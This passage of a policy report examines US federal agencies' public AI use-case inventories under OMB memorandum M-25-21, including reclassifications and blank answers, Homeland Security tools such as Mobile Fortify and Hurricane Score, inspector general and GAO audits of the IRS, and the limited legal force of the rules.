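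Agencies reported common commercial tools in a separate file, by task rather than by individual use. As Das and colleagues point out, 37 of the 45 agencies in that file named Microsoft Copilot, but the file doesn't show what data Copilot handles or who checks its output. An agency must still list a high-impact use of such a tool in its own row. If examiners at the benefits agency start asking Copilot whether claims look suspicious, the public will learn of it only if someone at the agency notices the new use and classifies it correctly.

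### Linking the same systems across three years

Most research on the inventories covers one year at a time. Das and colleagues, at Cornell University and the University of Toronto, compared the 2023, 2024 and 2025 releases to see what happened to the entries for the same systems.

Matching systems between the 2024 and 2025 files was hard because the 2024 file had no identification numbers, 704 entries in the 2025 file also lacked them, and agencies renamed their systems. The researchers first linked entries within each agency whose titles matched, including some in which one title was a longer version of the other. They then scored the remaining pairs on how similar their titles, descriptions and offices were, with the title counting for 72% of the score. An algorithm proposed the best pairings, and one of the researchers checked the plausible ones by hand. For example, the researcher accepted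 "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype)" as the same system as "Taxpayer 90" but rejected a match between a climate change tool and an asset assessment tool.

The method linked 1,332 entries between 2024 and 2025, about 62% of the 2024 list. Matching titles produced 1,162 of these links, and the manual check added 170. Only 150 systems could be followed through all three years. An unlinked system may have ended, or its agency may have renamed it, merged it with another or moved it to a different office.

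The comparison covers only questions that an entry had to answer in both years, because otherwise a blank might mean only that the rules had changed. This left 548 entries for the question about how the agency obtained the system, but 26 for the question about an impact assessment. Nine of those 26 had an answer in 2024 and a blank in 2025, which is a worrying share, though the sample is small.

### The missing question about human involvement

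The 2024 inventory included a question on whether the AI could, without direct human involvement, carry out a decision or action with a significant impact on rights or safety. More than 60% of the answers were "no." A "no" was the closest an agency came to publicly attesting that a human was involved in a given use.

A "no" answer was only weak evidence of effective oversight, because it did not show whether the person had time to read the file or ever disagreed with the AI. Still, it gave auditors and journalists a specific claim to check, and a wrong answer would have been embarrassing. OMB dropped the question for 2025.

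OMB also stopped asking how agencies notify people about the AI, whether people can opt out, and whether documentation of the system's performance and intended use is available for review. In 2024, only 17% of entries reported complete documentation. However, OMB added questions about operator training and a fail-safe to the 2025 form.

Das and colleagues found that agencies' other answers often named someone who could review or correct an output, but rarely explained how that person weighed it against other evidence. They give the example of Nediser, a radiology tool at VA. In 2024, the department compared the tool to a resident who drafts reports for a senior radiologist to review. In 2025, the department wrote that the system "always requires human in the loop." The 2024 description is more useful because it identifies the reviewer's profession and what the reviewer receives.

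### Uses that left the high-impact class

Das and colleagues also traced how agencies classified the same systems before and after the change of administration.

| Class in 2024 | High-impact in 2025 | Presumed high-impact, but not | Not high-impact | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rights- or safety-impacting (272 uses) | 228 | 16 | 28 | 0 |
| Neither (1,045 uses) | 13 | 44 | 902 | 86 |

Of the 272 uses in the riskier classes, 44 (about one in six) left the high-impact class. Agencies did not have to give a written justification for the 28 that became simply "not high-impact", and they gave no reason for 18 of them, including all of VA's.

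Some of these changes may be correct, because OMB had shortened its list of presumed categories and an agency may have overstated a risk in 2024. The new class also made some information public. Agencies had previously put 44 uses in neither risk class but now labeled them "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact", which meant they had to explain why the uses did not qualify. But when an agency gives no reason for a change, a reader cannot tell whether it was a correction or an attempt to avoid the minimum practices.

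Some changes in classification are hard to understand because the descriptions stayed the same. The Justice Department moved LexisNexis Accurint, a commercial search product, out of the riskier class but described its outputs in the same words in both years. The department also listed PATTERN, which scores prisoners' risk of reoffending, twice in 2025. The Office of Justice Programs classed it as high-impact, but the Federal Bureau of Prisons did not. The definition depends on use, and the two offices might use the scores differently, but the scores seem most likely to matter at the Bureau, which runs the prisons.

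Of the 110 uses in the "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact" class, 109 had a justification. Only 69 distinct texts appeared among these, which Das and colleagues took as a sign that agencies may have assessed broad types of AI rather than individual uses. But most of the repetition came from the Justice Department, which used the same sentence for all 32 of its entries, stating that the AI's output was not a principal basis for the decisions covered by the definition. The other 77 justifications contained at least 68 different texts.

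Entries with different wording did not always give better reasons for deciding that a use was not high-impact. Some agencies pointed to the people who use the output. Homeland Security, for example, wrote that one tool's results could serve only as "investigative leads", but it did not explain how analysts weigh them. Others cited a limit on the use, such as travelers' freedom to decline a face scan at airline check-in. Several Energy Department entries stated that the impact "has not been determined", which justifies postponing the classification but not deciding that the use is not high-impact.

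Valerie Wirtschafter, who studies AI policy at the Brookings Institution, told FedScoop that the "principal basis" standard behind many of these decisions was "extremely narrow." Friedler, who had contributed to Young's memorandum, thought it would be easier to ask whether the AI was part of the decision-making process. That test would lead to fewer disputes, but it would also cover many minor tools.

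Agencies were divided over whether tools that sort cases are high-impact, and classed almost half of them that way, according to Das and colleagues. The Social Security Administration has several such tools. One finds disability claims that are very likely to succeed, so that staff can decide them quickly, and others flag claims with a high likelihood of error.

### Blank and uninformative answers

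Agencies reported established operator training for only 18.1% of their deployed high-impact uses and left the description of potential impacts blank for 44.9%. VA accounted for 94 of the 102 missing descriptions and left the training question blank for every entry. Without VA's 94 deployed uses, the share with established training would be about 31%, and the share with no description of impacts would be about 6%.

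The inventory therefore shows that one large department, VA, had not reported any impact analyses, not that nearly half of deployed high-impact uses had none. VA later filled in the missing fields, so the study's percentages do not describe its latest inventory. A training rate of 31% is still low for a basic precaution. Justice reported that training was in progress for all of its deployed high-impact uses.

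Many completed answers contained little information. For a résumé screening tool already in use, Homeland Security wrote that "potential impacts will be identified during AI Impact Assessment." The Justice Department often wrote that the person responsible had relied on the department's AI governance practices to evaluate the risks. Customs and Border Protection was more candid about a model that assesses passengers, acknowledging false positives and possible bias against certain types of travelers, but it did not explain who reviews a flagged traveler or how anyone would notice a missed threat.

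Some information also disappeared between years. In 2024, VA listed the data behind its Care Assessment Needs Score, including diagnoses, laboratory results and social history, and named race and age among the model's features. In 2025, the entry's fields for data, demographic features and use of personally identifiable information were blank. Friedler told FedScoop that VA might still be taking the same care, but that the missing detail gave her less confidence that it was.

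The Justice Department left the question about an authorization to operate, the security approval, blank for every entry in 2024 and answered it for every entry in 2025. Among the linked uses, Justice accounted for 105 of the 110 new answers, and VA accounted for 84 of the 89 new blanks. The Interior Department's answers went from mostly "yes" to mostly "no", but it is not clear that any system lost its approval. Staff may have interpreted the question differently, because one authorization can cover a large system that contains several AI tools.

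Das and colleagues relied on public answers and did not watch anyone use the systems. Their matching rules could have missed systems that changed a great deal. They closely read only entries from the riskier classes, so their account of oversight may not apply to ordinary uses. They discussed their interpretations of the text but did not measure how often independent readers would agree. These limits affect the judgments about vague answers more than the counts of blank answers.

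### What happened at the April 2026 deadline

FedScoop contacted 28 agencies to check whether they had met the 3 April 2026 deadline, and compared several of the replies with the agencies' updated inventories.

| Agency | Its explanation | What its inventory showed |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | It had paused or ended every use that fell short | One high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information |
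| NASA | It had removed uses that fell short, and its one high-impact use had proper guardrails | Monitoring still in progress and no completed independent review |
| Veterans Affairs | It had complied | Answers to all nine questions for 90 deployed high-impact uses; four others moved back to development or retired |
| State | It had not decommissioned any use | One high-impact use retired after a pilot; no information about appeals for the other two |
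| Environmental Protection Agency | It was still checking its uses and would correct any problems | One use reclassified as not high-impact; the one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet all the requirements |
| Energy | No reply | Both deployed high-impact uses reclassified as not high-impact |
| General Services Administration | It had not had to end any use | No classification by risk |

NASA's answers contradict its explanation most clearly. Without an independent review, the use did not meet the minimum practices unless NASA had a waiver. The agency had not finished the required work, though its staff may have had good safeguards.

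VA made the most progress. Its 90 uses included tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. The four uses it withdrew from deployment were exempt from the risk management practices only if staff had stopped using the software. The inventory shows their new label but not whether the software is switched off.

The changes at Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency may also be reasonable. Energy's two uses were the Copilot tools at Oak Ridge, and a general office assistant is often not a principal basis for any decision. The Environmental Protection Agency's reclassified use was a records management system. But an agency that concludes just before a deadline that a tool was never high-impact should explain why, because otherwise the reclassification looks like a way to avoid finishing the required work.

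The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security had not posted updates when FedScoop published its findings. A department could have finished its risk files without revising the public spreadsheet, so a late update does not prove that it broke the rules. Homeland Security had also spent more than 50 days in a partial shutdown. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution did not accept this as an excuse because the department had known the deadline for a year. Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) said agencies had been working on similar practices since Young's memorandum of March 2024.

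Anex-Ries also wrote CDT's one-year review of the federal rules, published that month. In the review's summary, the Center for Democracy & Technology (2026) described "progress on paper, but gaps in practice" and blamed shrinking resources, unclear requirements and ideological pressure. The April inventories are consistent with the progress on paper. Evidence of actual practice has to come from inside the agencies, and the missing answers about NASA's review and State's appeals are only hints of what happens there.

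### Homeland Security's update in July 2026

In January 2026, the Department of Homeland Security listed 51 active AI uses as high-impact and another 46 as presumed high-impact but determined not to be, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security*. One of the 46 was ELITE, a Palantir tool that helps immigration officers extract information from documents such as warrants. The department argued that ELITE's outputs were not a principal basis for decisions because they were limited to address data in a standard format. But an address can determine where officers go, so whether the argument holds depends on what else they check first.

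The department updated its inventory in July, more than three months after the deadline. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reported that the department had generally filled in the risk sections for its high-impact uses. Anex-Ries credited the department for updating the list during the year but asked what had been happening between April and July with uses for which it had previously listed no safeguards.

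Several entries became less informative. CBP removed a mobile identity tool for travelers from the high-impact class without giving a reason and deleted its earlier answers about risk. Tom Bowman, a policy counsel at CDT, said the agency "had previously done the work, but then deleted the evidence of it." The department did explain its decision on a visa database with face recognition, which it described as an advanced search function rather than a principal basis for decisions.

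Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) changed a license plate tool's listing from deployed back to pilot and deleted its answers to the risk questions, all of which had been "in-progress." The tool had been operating since September 2025. For it to qualify as a pilot, ICE had to reduce its scale, set an end date and obtain a certification. The new label alone does not show that ICE had done so.

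Other entries improved. The Transportation Security Administration reclassified a screening tool called Answer Engine as high-impact and described its safeguards, although it marked an appeal process as not applicable. ICE described its live translation tool in detail, including the vendor, the risks and the steps to reduce them. That entry also showed that ICE had been using the tool since June 2025. The previous inventory had listed it as still in development, so for about a year the public could not have learned from the inventory that ICE was using it in immigration interviews.

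Homeland Security did not respond to FedScoop's request for comment before publication, so its reasons for most of these changes are unknown. Some may be corrections. Wirtschafter thought the unevenness was partly due to differences among the people filling in the entries.

### Hurricane Score

In the same update, Homeland Security listed Hurricane Score as retired. ICE had used the tool since February 2019 to score people who live in the community while their immigration cases proceed. Scores ranged from one to five, and a higher score indicated a greater chance that the person would abscond. In its entry, ICE acknowledged that a wrong score could lead to requirements that were too strict or too lenient.

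Das and colleagues compared the entries for the two years before ICE retired the tool:

| | 2024 entry | 2025 entry |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of error | False positives and bias | False positives only |
| How ICE addressed them | Error analysis in testing, and monitoring | The score is "one of many factors" in managing a case |
| Country of origin | Listed among the demographic features | Not listed |
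| Contesting the outcome | An established process | Law precludes an appeal |

ICE gave no reason for the changes. It may have stopped using country of origin, which would be an important improvement, or it may only have stopped listing it. The change on appeals is just as hard to interpret because the two years' forms worded the question differently. ICE may have meant an informal way to challenge a score in 2024 and a formal appeal in 2025. A person under supervision would need to know which existed.

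ICE also relies more heavily on human judgment in the 2025 entry. It describes the score as one of many factors, which suggests that an officer can set it aside, but ICE did not state how often officers did so or what else they considered. Wirtschafter guessed that ICE had dropped the tool because it did not help as the agency had intended. If so, comparing the scores with who later absconded might have shown the problem years earlier.

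### Mobile Fortify

Mobile Fortify is an app that lets immigration agents photograph someone and compare the image with government records to identify them. ICE and CBP both listed it as high-impact in January 2026. The Department of Homeland Security entry for ICE lists 20 May 2025 as the date the app went into operation.

Eight months later, ICE still described the pre-deployment testing and the impact assessment as "in-progress." FedScoop reported that ICE had also not identified the potential impacts, finished its monitoring procedures, or established a fail-safe or an appeal process. ICE did report an authorization to operate, which means the app had passed the ordinary security check before ICE had finished assessing how a wrong match might affect someone.

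This did not yet violate the April deadline, and the inventory at least makes the gaps visible. But the practices are meant to inform the decision to deploy. An assessment that ICE completes after agents have used the app for a year cannot prevent harm from that year, and the official who signs it may find it hard to withdraw a tool that agents rely on.

In its entry on testing, ICE wrote that it had not trained, tested or evaluated the face recognition models, because CBP runs them with technology from the company NEC and the app only displays the results. ICE could reasonably rely on CBP's tests if they were done in conditions similar to those of its own operations. But a model that works well on posed photographs at a border crossing may do worse on a hurried photograph taken in the street at night. ICE would need to test for that difference itself or ask CBP to do so.

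*ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC*, published by Biometric Update, criticized the inventory for describing such systems one at a time. A match can feed into other databases and affect someone's admission to the country or travel privileges, but no entry shows how the information gets from the photograph to the final decision. The person photographed might face a consequence months later without knowing that an earlier match caused it.

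More police officers may soon make this kind of search. *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) described a Homeland Security document with plans to give local police the face recognition technology that federal immigration agents use. *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reported that more than a thousand agencies could get an app that checks people's immigration status. If that app is Mobile Fortify or uses the same models, ICE should reassess the risks for officers with different training and reasons for stopping people. M-25-21 might not cover a police department that scans faces for its own purposes.

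FedScoop's account of the July update mentions no new answers for Mobile Fortify, but the January entry may not reflect the app's current status.

### Why outsiders struggle to follow one system

The inventory is only one of the public records that may describe a federal AI system. *Triangulating Across US Federal AI Transparency Regimes* (Lurie, Fauser and colleagues, 2026) compares it with two others. Agencies use system-of-records notices to describe files they keep on individuals, and they submit information collection requests to OMB when they want to gather information from the public.

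At the benefits agency, a records notice might cover the claims database, a collection request might cover the application form, and an inventory entry might cover the fraud tool. A claimant would need all three to understand which answers on the form could lead to a flag. According to Das and colleagues, Lurie and colleagues found that systems are hard to track because they have no lasting identifiers, the records describe them at different levels of detail, and the inventory comes out only once a year. One notice may cover a whole database that several AI tools use, so even correctly matching a notice to a tool may reveal little about that tool.

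Agencies could solve part of this problem with little work by publishing the unique identifier for each use. OMB already required them to assign these identifiers and not to reuse those of retired systems, but it let them remove the identifiers from the public version of the inventory. Publishing them would save researchers much of the matching that Das and colleagues had to do. They also want agencies to explain every reclassification and keep earlier answers visible, and they want the public file to distinguish blank answers from answers that the rules no longer require.

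Their recommendation on human oversight would require more work, because agencies would have to state when review happens, what evidence the reviewer sees, whether the reviewer can reject the output, and how much training and time the reviewer has. The benefits agency could answer most of this in a few sentences, and a claimant could then tell a three-minute review from a half-hour one. Agencies might object that details about fraud or security tools would help people evade them. That is a good reason to withhold the threshold for a flag, but agencies could still publish how long a review takes.

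As of early December 2026, OMB does not appear to have published instructions for the 2026 inventory. It may have sent them to agencies privately, as it first did in 2025. Until they are public, outsiders cannot tell whether the question about human involvement will return. Under the 2025 instructions, an agency must list a retired system in the next inventory but may omit it after that. If OMB keeps that rule, ICE could list Hurricane Score once more, as retired, before dropping it.

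## Audits, enforcement and legal force

Readers of a public inventory can see that an answer is vague or has changed, but they can seldom tell whether it is false. To find out, someone has to compare the risk file with the system's logs and question the staff. An agency's inspector general or GAO can do this. OMB can ask for the documents, and an employee who knows that a statement is false can report it. But none of them runs the system, so switching the AI off is left to the agency whose statement is in doubt.

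### The duty to stop a non-compliant use

If a high-impact use does not meet the minimum practices, M-25-21 requires the agency to "safely discontinue use of the AI functionality." The duty covers only the part of a system that relies on AI, so the benefits agency would have to turn off the fraud tool's flags but could keep the claims database that displays them. "Safely" matters most where people depend on the AI. For example, a hospital should have nurses ready to check for infections before it turns off an AI infection alarm.

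Vought set no time limit for stopping the use of a system, so an agency could take months to wind it down and call the delay a safety measure. Young's memorandum had let agencies ask OMB for up to an extra year to comply. Vought dropped that option, so an agency that misses the deadline must stop using the system, get a waiver or run it as a certified pilot.

M-25-21 also does not name the official who decides that a use must stop. The decision presumably falls to the Chief AI Officer, who oversees compliance. That officer will usually learn of a problem from the people running the system. At the benefits agency, this is the claims manager, who wants the tool and signed for its risks. Reporting the problem would mean admitting that the file was incomplete, and M-25-21 sets no penalty for failing to report it.

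Other laws make it a crime, even for a federal employee, to knowingly make a false statement about a material fact in federal business, so an official who invented test results could face prosecution. Most doubtful attestations would be much harder to prosecute, because an official who calls three-minute reviews "suitable" oversight is giving an opinion, and one who signs an impact assessment is stating little more than that they accept the risk.

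### What OMB can do

OMB can ask an agency about its compliance in "periodic accountability reviews", through the inventory or at any other time. Its power to make an agency stop using AI is less obvious, and someone who commented on the 2023 draft of Young's memorandum doubted that it had any. OMB replied that its authority came from three places:

- The AI in Government Act directs OMB to issue a memorandum to agencies about their use of AI.
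- The Advancing American AI Act directs OMB to address "any other issue or concern" that its director finds relevant to appropriate use and the protection of data.
- Older laws let OMB set binding policies for how the whole government manages information and technology.

This reply defended Young's memorandum, but Vought relied on the same two AI acts. The second act is the weakest support for an order to stop. OMB's quotation comes from a subsection that Vought cited as the basis for guidance on contracts, so an agency that built its own tool could argue that the quoted words apply only to purchases. The older authority is broader because it covers information technology in general. A court may never have to settle the question, since most agency heads answer to the president, who can tell them to comply.

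Some commenters wanted OMB to make budget approvals depend on compliance. OMB refused to commit to this in advance, partly because the statutes do not specify such a penalty, and said it had other ways to supervise agencies. It could still raise a missing risk file when it reviews an agency's budget request. Cutting the budget could backfire if the agency had skipped the tests because it lacked the staff to run them.

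OMB also rejected a proposal that agencies' public compliance plans name the officer responsible for each significant decision. It argued that staff change too often for a fixed list to improve accountability, and encouraged agencies to keep the names internally. As a result, a claimant probably cannot find out who approved the fraud tool, although an auditor can.

### The inspector general's audit of the IRS

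The clearest test so far of an agency's statements is *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Practices*, a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS. TIGTA issued the report on 24 September 2026, according to Targeted News Service.

TIGTA interviewed IRS program managers and data scientists and looked at how they had documented their data checks in the impact assessments. Bracken (2026) reports in *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* that only one of five cases had documents describing the testing.

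Staff told TIGTA's auditors that they had checked the data and considered whether it suited each use, and TIGTA did not conclude that they had skipped this work. For four of the cases, though, a later reviewer would have little evidence besides the staff's word. If the benefits agency said it had tested the fraud tool on several thousand old claims but had kept no results, nobody could tell whether the tool had wrongly flagged 5% or 15% of the honest claims, or whether the test had taken place.

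Five cases are too few to give a reliable percentage for the whole IRS, so the managers' explanation is more informative. Research, Applied Analytics and Statistics, the unit that oversees the IRS's AI inventory, agreed that better documentation would probably improve decisions about risk. But according to TIGTA, its managers "did not prioritize" documenting or standardizing data checks for high-impact models.

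TIGTA recommended that the IRS adopt standard procedures for judging data quality and document whether the data fits each use. Bracken reports that IRS management agreed and said it had already made these changes. TIGTA also recommended that the IRS follow OMB's risk management requirements. The IRS agreed and said it would complete impact assessments of the high-impact AI it had already deployed by November 2026.

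In that reply, the IRS in effect admitted that some assessments were unfinished nearly six months after the April deadline. Cohn (2026), in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*, likewise reports that the IRS had not yet assessed the risks in some cases. Unless those uses had waivers or qualified as pilots, the IRS should have stopped them in April and restarted them once the assessments were complete. In its reply, it instead treated the assessments as work to finish while the AI was in use. If OMB accepts this, other agencies have little reason to stop using AI that they have not assessed.

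TIGTA had warned the IRS about its AI governance almost two years earlier, in November 2024. *Governance Efforts Should Be Accelerated To Ensure the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2024) examined how the IRS governed AI, which the agency had used in some form since about 2008. TIGTA recommended that the IRS speed up its new governance structure and use its traffic logs to restrict access to outside AI sites where employees might reveal taxpayers' information. A federal website still listed both recommendations as open a year later.

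The IRS has since published a manual that assigns these duties, including reviewing decisions that a presumed high-impact use is not high-impact. TIGTA's 2026 findings suggest that the IRS was not yet routinely following its written procedures.

TIGTA has audited results as well as paperwork. A 2025 audit concluded that the IRS could make better use of examination results in the AI that helps select tax returns for examination. Those results are a sensible check on the tool because they show whether the suspicion about a return was justified. Another audit covered the IRS's collection chatbots, which serve millions of taxpayers a year. CPA Practice Advisor's *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* reports that an IRS commissioner acknowledged TIGTA's findings on performance measurement, data reliability and oversight. An inspector general can audit a tool like this whether or not the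 agency classes it as high-impact.

### What GAO found missing from the IRS inventory

An auditor who starts from the inventory will overlook any AI that the agency left out. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit conducted from April 2024 to March 2026, tested the IRS's internal list for such omissions. GAO searched documents and interviewed officials to find missing entries. It also checked whether staff had filled in the required fields and whether the dates were consistent.

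The IRS's internal inventory listed 126 active AI uses in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022. Of these, 77 were still in development. The IRS had marked 65 of the 126 as too sensitive to publish or as exempt research. These exclusions may have been proper, but they left 61 uses, less than half of the list, that the public could expect to see.

GAO found several kinds of gaps:

- **Missing benefits:** more than a quarter of the uses had no information on how they would help the agency.
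- **Missing tools:** the inventory left out several AI tools from contractors that officials said were meant to help build criminal cases.
- **Late entries:** 43 uses that began before August 2022 did not appear in the internal inventory until 2023 or later.

The IRS began work in November 2022 on a tool that looks for possible insider threats among users of its systems, but did not list it in the inventory until June 2025. Officials blamed some delays on changing rules about what to list and the time it took to explain those rules within the agency. The omission of the criminal investigation tools is more serious because OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when it serves as a principal basis for identifying criminal suspects. Leaving such a tool out of the inventory may mean that nobody asks for its risk file.

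GAO also found that the IRS was losing the people who could fix these problems. Officials in the Research, Applied Analytics and Statistics group said it had lost 63 employees who worked full- or part-time on AI. The IRS planned to use more AI but had not identified the skills it needed or planned how to fill the gaps. TIGTA later found that test documents were missing for work the same group oversaw. Neither audit shows that the departures caused the poor records, but a smaller staff will have less time to document its tests.

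GAO made eight recommendations, and the IRS agreed with all of them. They include a workforce plan, quality checks on inventory entries and clearer instructions so that staff report every AI use. GAO's inventory data predates the April 2026 deadline, so the audit cannot show whether the IRS complied with the minimum practices. The audit does show that a count of compliant uses can be misleading, because uses missing from the inventory are never counted as failures.

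### Audits at Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs

Inspectors general at other departments have found related weaknesses. In January 2025, Homeland Security's inspector general made 20 recommendations to improve the department's governance of AI. The audit predates Vought's memorandum, so it did not measure compliance with the current rules.

A year later, VA's inspector general warned that the department's health system had no formal mechanism to identify, track and resolve risks from generative AI chat tools used in patient care. The warning matters because VA reported nearly half of the government's high-impact uses. An agency can complete an impact assessment for each tool and still have no reliable way for a doctor to report that a chatbot left a drug allergy out of a summary.

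Inspectors general can demand records that outsiders never see, but they can only recommend changes. M-25-21 does not mention inspectors general, although it leaves all officials' existing powers in place. If the benefits agency agreed with every recommendation but made none of the changes, its inspector general could report this to Congress but could not turn off the fraud tool.

### Why claimants cannot enforce the memorandum

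A footnote in M-25-21 states that the memorandum "does not create rights or obligations for the public." A claimant who sued because the benefits agency had never completed an impact assessment would probably lose. Courts sometimes make agencies follow their own rules, especially rules meant to protect individuals, but they are less likely to enforce internal guidance that expressly disclaims rights. Under the same footnote, the rest of the memorandum is meant to stay in force if a court blocks any part of it.

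The Administrative Procedure Act, the main law on challenging federal agencies, lets courts order an agency to take an action it has unlawfully withheld. But in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court limited such orders to specific actions that the law requires. A judge might well decide that a management memorandum is not law in this sense. Even if it were, the duty to provide "suitable" oversight would be too vague to enforce easily.

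The claimant has a better chance of challenging the decision to stop the payment. After using any appeal the agency offers, the claimant can usually ask a court to overturn it. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can set aside a decision that is arbitrary or that the agency has not reasonably explained. "The software flagged the claim" would be a poor explanation if the agency could not show what the software had found.

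The risk file could help a legal challenge even though the memorandum creates no rights. If the file showed that 4,950 of 5,750 flags were wrong, a lawyer could argue that the agency had relied on evidence it knew to be weak. But the lawyer would first have to learn that the tool existed and obtain the file. The agency might argue that the examiner never saw the file, so it was not part of the record of the decision. A Freedom of Information Act request might also fail, because agencies can withhold some internal deliberations and investigative methods.

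### Other laws that protect people

A waiver excuses an agency only from OMB's practices. When commenters worried in 2023 that an agency might use a waiver to avoid notifying people, OMB answered that the practices add to existing legal duties. If the Constitution or a statute entitles a claimant to notice, the Chief AI Officer cannot waive that requirement.

**Due process** is the constitutional right to fair procedures before the government takes away something a person is entitled to, including many benefits. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability payments, the Supreme Court told judges to weigh the person's interest, the risk of error and the value of extra safeguards, and the burden on the government. Eldridge lost because the Court found the existing written procedures adequate without a hearing before payments stopped. A claimant whose payments stopped solely because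 of a flag would have a stronger case, since about six out of seven flags in the example are wrong and a half-hour review could catch many of those errors.

Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud, often with no human review. The state later found that 93% of the fully automated findings it re-examined were wrong. In 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court held that claimants could seek damages under the state constitution. Victims of a federal system would find it harder to get damages, because the Administrative Procedure Act does not provide them and the US Supreme Court has become very reluctant to allow damages suits against federal officials for constitutional violations.

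**Privacy law** contains something close to a human-in-the-loop rule. Congress amended the Privacy Act in 1988 to cover computer matching, in which an agency compares its records with another organization's, for example to find benefit recipients with undeclared income. The agency generally may not cut off a payment because of a match until it has independently verified the information, notified the person and allowed time for a reply. Unlike M-25-21, this rule is set by statute, but it covers only certain kinds of matching, so a fraud tool that scored claims using only the agency's own data could fall outside it. The Privacy Act also mainly protects citizens and permanent residents, which excludes many of the people immigration agencies score or identify.

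Discrimination law offers uneven protection. Applicants for federal jobs can challenge a screening tool that disproportionately rejects people of one race, even if nobody intended this. Benefit claimants who allege racial discrimination by a federal agency usually have to rely on the Constitution, and must then prove intent. Suppose a tool wrongly flagged 14% of honest claimants of one race and 4% of all other honest claimants. The difference would be good evidence that the agency should fix the tool, but it would not prove that anyone meant to discriminate. Disabled claimants can also rely on the Rehabilitation Act, which covers federal agencies' own programs.

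In October 2025, three labor unions also brought a constitutional challenge, suing the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security over the use of AI and other automated tools to monitor visa holders' social media. The unions argue that the monitoring punishes and discourages protected speech. The agencies could not rebut that argument with a complete risk file, because a tool can identify posts accurately and still be used for an unconstitutional purpose.

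### Which duties could disappear

Congress has put some of the reporting into law, but most of the safeguards depend on OMB.

| Duty | Where it comes from | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a compliance plan | AI in Government Act of 2020 | 2036 |
| Keep a public inventory of AI uses | Advancing American AI Act of 2022 | Early 2028, five years after the duty began |
| Hold a council of Chief AI Officers | M-25-21 | April 2030, unless OMB extends it |
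| Have a Chief AI Officer | M-25-21 | When OMB changes the memorandum |
| Follow the minimum practices, or stop the use | M-25-21 | When OMB changes the memorandum |

The duty to publish compliance plans will outlast the other statutory duty, but it does not itself require human oversight. Each plan explains how an agency will follow OMB's current memorandum. If OMB removed the human oversight requirement from that memorandum, agencies would still have to publish plans, but the plans would no longer have to mention oversight.

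The inventory is more useful to outsiders, but the statutory requirement to publish it expires sooner, in 2028. Executive Order 13960 also requires an inventory, so agencies might keep publishing after that, but a president can revoke an executive order without Congress. The statute also leaves many details to OMB, which allowed OMB to drop the question about human involvement from the 2025 form.

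Because the safeguards are in a memorandum, OMB can correct a bad definition or add a new category of risk without waiting for Congress, and the laws behind the memorandum require periodic updates. But OMB can weaken a safeguard just as quickly, as it did when it dropped the duty to notify people harmed by AI-assisted decisions. Agencies may also be reluctant to spend years building a careful review process when the previous version of the rules lasted only about a year.

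Congress has considered making such safeguards permanent. The PREPARED for AI Act, which Senators Gary Peters and Thom Tillis introduced in June 2024, would have required agencies to classify the risks of their AI and take precautions before buying or using it. A Senate committee approved the bill, but it lapsed when that Congress ended. Any similar bill still pending in December 2026 will also lapse when the new Congress meets in January.
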